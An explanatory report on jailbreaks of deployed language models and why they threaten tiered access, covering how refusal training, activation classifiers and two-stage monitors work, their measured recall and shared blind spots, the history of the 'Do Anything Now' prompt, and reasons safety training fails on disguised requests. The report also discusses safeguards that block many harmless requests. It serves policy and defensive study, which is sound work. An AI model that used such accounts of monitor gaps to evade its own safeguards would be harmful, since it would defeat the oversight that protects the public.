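# Jailbreaks of deployed AI models and why they undermine tiered access

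## What is a jailbreak, and what is tiered access?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer uses to stop it from giving dangerous help. Under tiered access, a developer gives users different capabilities of a model depending on how much it trusts them. The public gets a version with full safeguards, and vetted users get a more permissive one. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models in tiers in 2026, mainly because those models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Jailbreaks matter to tiered access because they may give users of the public version some of the capabilities reserved for vetted users.

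The models this report covers are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write code, and they increasingly carry out long tasks on their own.

### What safeguards leave in place

A language model learns dangerous abilities in training along with useful ones. A developer can try to prevent this by removing harmful material from the training data. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this approach as promising, but the datasets are so large that a developer can hardly be sure of having caught everything. For some abilities, there is also no separate harmful material to remove. Programming skill is much of what customers pay for, and an attacker can use the same skill to attack other people's computers. Such abilities are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for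 defence or research and also to cause harm.

So developers mostly leave the abilities in the model and restrict their use. In a talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defined safeguards as roughly the technical controls that model providers use against AI-specific attacks. Some of these controls are inside the model, such as refusal training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Others are outside it, mainly classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that flag or block dangerous inputs and outputs.

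Neither safety training nor filtering takes away a model's ability to give forbidden answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses what a model can do but removes little of it. One reason to believe this is that further training on an unrelated task can accidentally bring the suppressed behaviour back, which would be hard to explain if the ability were gone. Filters on inputs and outputs leave the underlying model unchanged. Jailbreak results also suggest that the ability remains. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the universal jailbreaks that the institute found drew out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

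Filtering the training data is a partial exception. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models stayed resistant even after 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material. But in October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models, though it would not necessarily survive retraining. A model with a search tool may also look up the knowledge it lacks. And nobody has shown how to filter hacking skill out of a leading commercial model while keeping its programming skill.

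### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank's briefing for policymakers, defines a jailbreak as extra content that a user adds to a forbidden request so that the system answers it anyway. Some companies and officials call this a "bypass."

Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works across many different prohibited requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares the universal kind to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, and contrasts it with the one-off toxic reply that someone posts on social media. Scope matters because serious harm usually takes many exchanges with a model, and an attacker who can unblock only one step of a twenty-step project still has to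 complete the other nineteen.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". A footnote in Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) requires that the technique let a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". UK AISI requires only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. A technique that got a model to answer most hacking questions in a short chat but failed on long autonomous tasks would probably count as universal under UK AISI's definition but might not under Anthropic's. The meaning of a report that testers found "no universal jailbreak" therefore depends on which definition they used.

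People can disagree about whether the mildest cases count as jailbreaks. Developers set their classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and a user who gets answers only to those probably harmless requests has gained very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes such cases as minor jailbreaks. But when a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, the company said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

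No developer claims to have eliminated narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones too. CNAS explains that a model or classifier learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. The learned boundary only approximates the one the developer wanted, and an attacker can look for requests where the two differ.

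### Other attacks that are easy to confuse with jailbreaks

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users can only send requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards rather than having to evade them. They can run the model without its classifiers and, as UK AISI notes, cheaply strip out its trained refusals with basic techniques. This applies both to a thief who breaks into a developer's servers, which is a problem for conventional computer security, and to anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot repair a weakness in the downloaded copies, because it does not host them.

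Definitions of a jailbreak vary. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, includes changes to a model's weights as well as prompts. The narrower sense, which covers only prompts, is more useful for tiered access because an unvetted customer of a closed model can only use prompts.

Jailbreaking is more often confused with prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 blog post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection, in a passage reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, as an attack on an application built on top of a model, carried out by mixing untrusted text with the developer's instructions. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward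 the user's emails. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the model's own restrictions. The categories overlap because, as Real Python points out, hidden text can itself contain a jailbreak. A leading industry list of security risks puts both under one heading.

### From "Do Anything Now" to guarded models

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people began testing its limits within days. *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022), published on 4 December, described the game of getting it to suggest crimes. The same month, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The student told Business Insider that the original took about an hour to write, and that ChatGPT's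 restrictions seemed to be blocking material that didn't need restricting. DAN was universal because users could attach it to almost any request. A researcher told Fortune (2023) that these hobbyists belonged to a tradition dating back to the 1950s, when enthusiasts learned to trick the telephone network.

People soon began sharing and refining jailbreaks online. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, most of which contributed a single prompt, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers tested the jailbreaks on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5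 and GPT-4, the models that then powered ChatGPT, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

OpenAI responded with an update on 6 November 2023, after which about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Yet light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86%, which suggests that the new defence detected particular texts better than the intent behind them. Separate filters helped little at that stage. The best of the three that Shen and colleagues tested cut the success rate by nine percentage points. UK AISI got similar results in an early round of tests on four models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that basic techniques drew harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers made five attempts.

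Developers then began to layer their defences, so that a harmful request had to get past several systems in a row. They placed stronger classifiers around their models, hired experts to attack them before release (red-teaming) and paid outsiders to report weaknesses. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its newest defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrow ones. But in April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an August comparison of safeguards against weapons-related and hacking requests, found that some systems resisted every family of widely available jailbreaks in the test, while others had numerous weaknesses.

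### One request, two right answers

Stronger safeguards worsened an older problem with refusal training, which in its basic form sorts prompts into safe ones the model should answer and unsafe ones it should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that this works well for a request for bomb-making instructions but badly in biology or cybersecurity, where a legitimate question can be harmless to answer in outline and dangerous to answer in full detail. Often the wording of a request cannot show whether it is legitimate, even in principle. Writing about the professional hackers companies hire to test their defences, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work is who is doing it and under what authorization. Tiered access is an attempt to use that information.

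OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of tiered access. A user asked for an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, targeting a publicly known vulnerability in a common tool for building websites. A security professional could run the exploit against their company's repaired servers to check that the repair worked, but someone else could use it to attack servers that have not been repaired. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With the settings for vetted defenders, it wrote the exploit and the documentation but refused a further request to try the exploit on a live target. Only an even more permissive version, available to a smaller group, carried out that request.

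The tiers in this example differ far more in what they refuse than in what they can do. OpenAI states that it trained the most permissive version primarily to refuse less, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5. Anthropic's June 2026 releases are a clearer example. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. When a Fable 5 customer makes a risky request, the system sends it to an older, weaker model.

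Both tiers use the same model. Only vetted users receive the permissive version, and only safeguards keep its abilities from everyone else. The boundary between the tiers therefore consists largely of refusal training and classifiers, which a jailbreak gets past. If Anthropic had instead sold the public a weaker model, a jailbreak could have extracted only what that model was able to do. A narrow jailbreak bypasses a small part of the safeguards and may have no practical value. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would, by Anthropic's own definition, let a stranger use the model as if it had no safeguards, which for hacking requests would be very close to using Mythos 5.

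## How is one model divided into tiers of access?

The wording of a request rarely shows whether a defender or an attacker is asking, so a developer that offers only one version of a model has to set the same limits for both. Loose limits help attackers, but strict limits get in the way of defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out a programme that relaxes the limits for people the company has checked.

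### The case for sorting users

The idea predates the programmes that now apply it. In a 2022 paper, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" to describe a developer keeping control of a model and letting people use it without handing it over. The developer can then allow safe uses and restrict dangerous ones, though Shevlane noted that it must also prevent users from getting around the restrictions. In its 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" to AI hacking skills, which aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who gets which capabilities. Depending on the danger, a developer might promote access to a capability, manage it or deny it by default. The think tank argued that even the strictest policy should favour defenders.

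OpenAI similarly argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk from a dual-use capability depends on the user, and on the evidence for trusting that user, as well as on the model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) summarized this as the premise that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. In February, OpenAI expected that several providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, and it wanted defenders to have its own best models first. On this view, a restricted tier gives defenders extra time, which helps only if they find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools elsewhere.

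How much of a model's ability a developer withholds from the public depends partly on whether the model is better at defence or attack. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, OpenAI's tests suggested that it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, treats this as a reason for broad access but warns that the opportunity may narrow. By September OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates this ability as "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's advanced hacking skills for a small group of testers.

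OpenAI has partly conceded the obvious objection to a private company choosing who gets the best defensive tools. In April it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised clear criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. Its present rules leave more to judgement. OpenAI considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others, and signing a contract does not guarantee approval. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it reason both to admit more customers and to avoid a scandal.

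### The same model with looser safeguards

The simplest way to create a tier is to keep the model unchanged and relax the systems around it. Trusted Access for Cyber largely began this way, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Everyone's version was trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and had classifiers to detect suspicious activity. People who verified their identity ran into the classifiers less often. A few invited organisations could ask for more permissive models.

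By May, when the main model was GPT-5.5, approved defenders could get help analysing malware, working out what a compiled program does, and checking that a fix had worked. OpenAI still blocked requests for help stealing credentials, hiding an intrusion, keeping access to a hacked system, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, without the classifiers that screened hacking requests from the public. Public users of Sol could still get help with security education, debugging and human-directed searches for flaws, but the classifiers blocked large-scale automated searches and the development of exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack.

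Anthropic used the same design for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it launched in June 2026, suspended soon afterwards and later restored. Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on an existing model's answers). Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system tells the user about each switch. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the customer than a refusal. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5.

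The two products performed very differently on hacking, however. Anthropic's system card for the pair reports that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests, because the classifiers kept handing requests over to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as exploit development. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked requests outright, the model made no progress on the hacking tasks. Nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers, so the result shows how well they recognise undisguised hacking requests.

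Each classifier covers a particular subject, so Anthropic can lift one and leave the others in place. Partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. For the public, it blocked Fable 5 from helping with most biology and chemistry, including much harmless work. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic widened the block after models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic feared it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

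Government tests of the models without their safeguards give some idea of how much ability the public version contains. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British institute AISI switched off both models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models broke in and solved the exercise, the institute's hardest to date. Customers can use the same two models with standard safeguards, and the institute cautions that its results do not describe performance with those safeguards on.

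### A separately trained permissive model

Switching off classifiers leaves the refusals trained into the model itself. A developer has to train the model further to loosen those, as OpenAI did for its highest tiers from April 2026. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused legitimate security work less often and could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's rules at the time reserved it for authorised offensive testing, such as developing exploits or attacking clients' systems with their consent.

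Professionals still met persistent refusals, and in August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on Sol. To measure the difference, it compiled a set of requests involving chains of exploits, ways around a login and ways to gain more control over a computer than one's account allows. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the models completed these shares of the requests:

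| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed Sol's cyber classifiers but raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on this set must therefore come from the model's own training, and someone who got past the classifiers alone would gain little on these requests. But the set contains only advanced requests, so it is weak evidence of how Blue affects everyday defensive work such as reviewing code. The figures also come from an internal OpenAI test, which measures how often a model responds to a request, not how often the response works.

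Other tests suggest that the gap of 93 percentage points in completed requests comes mostly from a difference in willingness, not skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym, and at finding serious unknown flaws in open-source software. But Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points for writing shorter reports. Sol with Blue access also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, although its lead narrowed when the models had twice as many turns. The extra training added some ability, but Sol, which anyone can use, already had most of GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill.

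That may change as the specialised models develop. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and called it a major leap in security research (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). The company trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026) reported in Fortune (*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*) that only a small number of approved customers received it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

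The counterpart in biology is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for drug discovery and other life-science research. It left preview in September, when eligible organisations worldwide could apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Its Discovery tier uses an existing model with stricter monitoring for everyday work, such as planning experiments and analysing data. Its Research tier is for work at the frontier and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that an organisation with Discovery access must pass a further review before moving up to the Research tier.

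### A model withheld from the public

A developer can also choose not to release any version of its strongest model to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in its Mythos class, only to the partners in Project Glasswing. For about two months, the public had no Mythos-class model to jailbreak.

The drawback of withholding a model is that people also lose its harmless uses. Programmers, scientists and the many defenders outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview, even for work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to give all its users abilities of this level once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it judged that its safeguards were strong enough and released Fable 5.

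OpenAI's specialised models are also closed to the public, but the closely related Sol is on general sale alongside GPT-5.6-Cyber's restricted release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it released the model to the public but at first withheld the permissive version. The public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, while safeguards blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Testers, including the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, got full access to its hacking skills. OpenAI declined to name the companies, Fortune reported. It planned to watch how the model performed for them before admitting others.

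### Who qualifies, and for what

Individuals mostly have to prove their identity to get access. Willison (2026) noted in April that people joined Trusted Access for Cyber by submitting a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona processed. Companies applied through an OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI's current form may also ask applicants about their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. An identity document shows who someone is, and perhaps whether they have a record of security work, but not what they will do with the model. To control how people use the model, OpenAI relies on legal declarations, limits on approved uses, account security and monitoring.

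By late 2026 the rules for Daybreak differed from model to model:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for organisations that also have Red | Fewer refusals |
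| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

These rules are tighter than the ones OpenAI first announced. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. Now only businesses can apply for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception. In September OpenAI said that Blue members would be able to use Astra for advanced security work once the testers had tried it, but they can now do so only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. OpenAI's case for broad access included independent researchers, but they have no regular way to get a permissive version of Astra, however thoroughly OpenAI has verified them.

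After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's programming app, the user then has to switch it on, because it is off by default. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for outside customers. Larger security companies have a separate partner programme for that purpose, and Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the firms that could put the models into their products and services. Some people who benefit from the restricted tier will therefore be customers of a partner, and OpenAI may never have reviewed them itself.

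Vetted users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's announcement of Daybreak describes removing the classifiers for Blue users, but the July system card states that OpenAI's access programmes keep monitoring and never permit the most dangerous categories of help. The current rules promise only fewer refusals and say that some safeguards can still block a request even with Red access. Vetted users may therefore also want a jailbreak to get help that their own tier forbids.

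The biology programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, has stricter entry requirements. It admits only organisations and gives them riskier dual-use answers from OpenAI's general models, such as help with laboratory work that the public version restricts. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, their place in the organisation and their authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission, as vaccine work does for a vaccine developer. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person to oversee access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI thus relies on the institution to supervise its own staff, which may be why individuals cannot apply.

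Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 by invitation. At launch, it upgraded every customer that already had Mythos Preview and said it would keep adding partners in consultation with the US government. It also planned a programme to which security organisations could apply, and a smaller one for life-science researchers. Until those programmes opened, a defender outside Glasswing could use Fable 5 like anyone else, but Opus 4.8 would answer their security questions.

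## How do safeguards hold back the public version, and why do they fail?

Anyone can use the public version of a powerful model, so the developer's systems have to decide request by request whether to help. Suppose someone without special access asks GPT-5.6 Sol to combine several flaws in a widely used program into one working attack. OpenAI reserves that kind of help for vetted users. To get it anyway, according to OpenAI's description, the person would have to get past both the model's training and several systems that monitor the conversation.

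### The path of one request

Sol may simply refuse, because OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to decline requests that break its safety policies, including requests written as jailbreaks. For biology, OpenAI chose training examples from real conversations, synthetic ones and mixtures of the two to cover many dangerous organisms and laboratory procedures. Sol would probably refuse to build the attack, since it rarely completed such advanced requests even for Daybreak Blue users.

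If Sol starts to answer, activation classifiers may interrupt it. Activations are the intermediate results a model calculates as it turns an input into an output. OpenAI trains the classifiers to recognise activation patterns that suggest the model is about to write something harmful. When a classifier detects one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. This may catch dangerous answers to requests that look innocent. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. Sol and the cheaper Terra have them, but Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three, does not.

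A two-stage monitor also scans the messages in every conversation. First, a fast topical classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A conversation about cooking should go no further. The request for an attack would go on to a reasoning monitor, a language model that OpenAI trained to identify which of the threats on its list, if any, an answer falls under. If the answer counts as high-risk, the monitor blocks it. This split presumably saves time and computing power, because the slower model reads only a small part of the traffic.

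The monitor is stricter than the model's own training. OpenAI uses it to block some dual-use help that Sol might otherwise give the public, such as advice on a failed experiment with a respiratory virus.

The layer that does most of the blocking varies by request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are code showing that a flaw can be exploited, with public safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue. The systems around the model therefore do nearly all the blocking for these requests, and someone who got past them would gain a lot. For the advanced requests that Sol rarely completed even with Blue access, an attacker would also have to overcome the model's training.

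Other automated systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and OpenAI may restrict or ban an account because of what they find. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, so users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming app can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. In September OpenAI kept the same monitor design for GPT-6 Astra and gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

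### What the monitor misses

A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. OpenAI measured the recall of the two-stage monitor as a whole, and also reported separate figures for prompts and for the model's answers:

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor therefore missed about one in 19 of the biology cases and one in five of the cybersecurity cases. It probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult. The set combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen among users. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. But results on a fixed test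 set don't measure how well the monitor would do against someone who studies its decisions and adapts to them. Recall also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that blocked every request would score 100%.

The table suggests that the checks on prompts and answers tend to miss the same cases. Assuming both checks cover the same cybersecurity conversations, only about 5% would get past both if they failed independently (0.251 × 0.202 ≈ 0.05), and overall recall would be about 95%. Actual recall is 80.6%, less than one percentage point better than the check on answers alone.

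Any set of safeguards can protect less than expected if its layers fail on the same requests. Suppose a model wrongly answers 6% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.3% of dangerous requests get an answer. If the monitor misses only requests that the model also answers, 5% get an answer, and the model's training adds no protection beyond the monitor's. OpenAI tries to keep the mistakes unrelated by training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers.

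A test of a later model shows why separate layers matter. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. One test used requests for help with evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused these requests, while every version with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. A customer using the early version with full safeguards would have noticed nothing wrong, but the model would rarely have refused someone who got past the classifiers.

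SecureBio had not seen that weakness in earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2, relays that OpenAI also saw the models become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what they refuse in response. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model resists jailbreaks as well as the previous one did.

### Four categories and a safety margin

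The reasoning monitor needs a list of what to block, and such lists are hard to write for dual-use subjects. Anthropic has published the one that guides the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, evading antivirus software | Block |
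| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, education | Allow |

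Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of these things, such as evading antivirus software, but it blocks these uses anyway because of the potential harm. High-risk dual-use requests are harder to judge because they include much of the daily work of security professionals, whose tests are meant to imitate real attacks. A restricted tier is most useful for these requests.

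The line between low-risk and high-risk requests also moves over time. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find flaws that many other models could find, since this help benefits defenders more than attackers. It wants to block searches for complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. The same request could therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor released a better model, and Anthropic would then have to update its classifiers.

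Even with a good list, a classifier will misjudge some requests, so developers deliberately block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request about cybersecurity has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign requests.

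A classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block 19,980, or about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one.

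Most Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker model, but people who work in security probably ran into the classifiers far more often than other customers. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a newly reported jailbreak and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

OpenAI has faced a similar trade-off in biology. In SecureBio tests that OpenAI published, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so it refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI also notes that GPT-6 Luna's good scores against jailbreaks may partly reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds.

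In return, the margin offers some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes a request look only slightly safer, the classifier may let through something from the margin while still blocking the core harmful requests. With a wider margin, the attacker has to disguise a dangerous request more thoroughly. The margin helps less against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look completely unrelated to hacking, because the classifier would then place the request far outside the margin.

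### Why a learned boundary leaves gaps

Training on examples of dangerous requests often helps a model respond safely to new ones, as long as nobody has disguised them. When OpenAI tested Sol without its outer safeguards, the model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests. But when OpenAI later tried a set of jailbreaks on severe biology topics, Sol refused only 10.3% of them. The score was low partly because OpenAI had instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. Still, the results show that a model can do well on ordinary dangerous requests and very badly on deliberately disguised ones.

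Better training can close much of this gap. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same severe biology jailbreaks and 91.5% of the cybersecurity ones, of which Sol refused 59.0%. Astra had probably not just memorised the attacks in its training, because half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. But Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12 of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, and an attacker can keep looking for others.

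*Jailbroken* (2023), an early and influential analysis by Wei and colleagues, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions but also to refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand and answer a dangerous request written in a form that the safety training didn't include.

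Researchers still use this explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to fit its patterns too closely. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and argues that the exact reasons for failure are not understood well enough. A developer that does not fully know why one jailbreak worked will struggle to predict which others will work.

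Wei and colleagues were writing about the model's own training, so their explanation applies only partly to the classifiers around it. A classifier does not have to answer the user, so helping and refusing do not conflict within it. The developer has to weigh the two when deciding how many harmless requests to block. Mismatched generalization probably matters more for classifiers. They are usually smaller than the model they guard, so the model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the classifier cannot.

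A professional tester and a criminal can send exactly the same words, so better training on the same text cannot solve the dual-use problem. A user can claim in the prompt to have authorisation, but a classifier cannot verify this, so the system must either accept the claim and let liars through or ignore it and refuse honest professionals.

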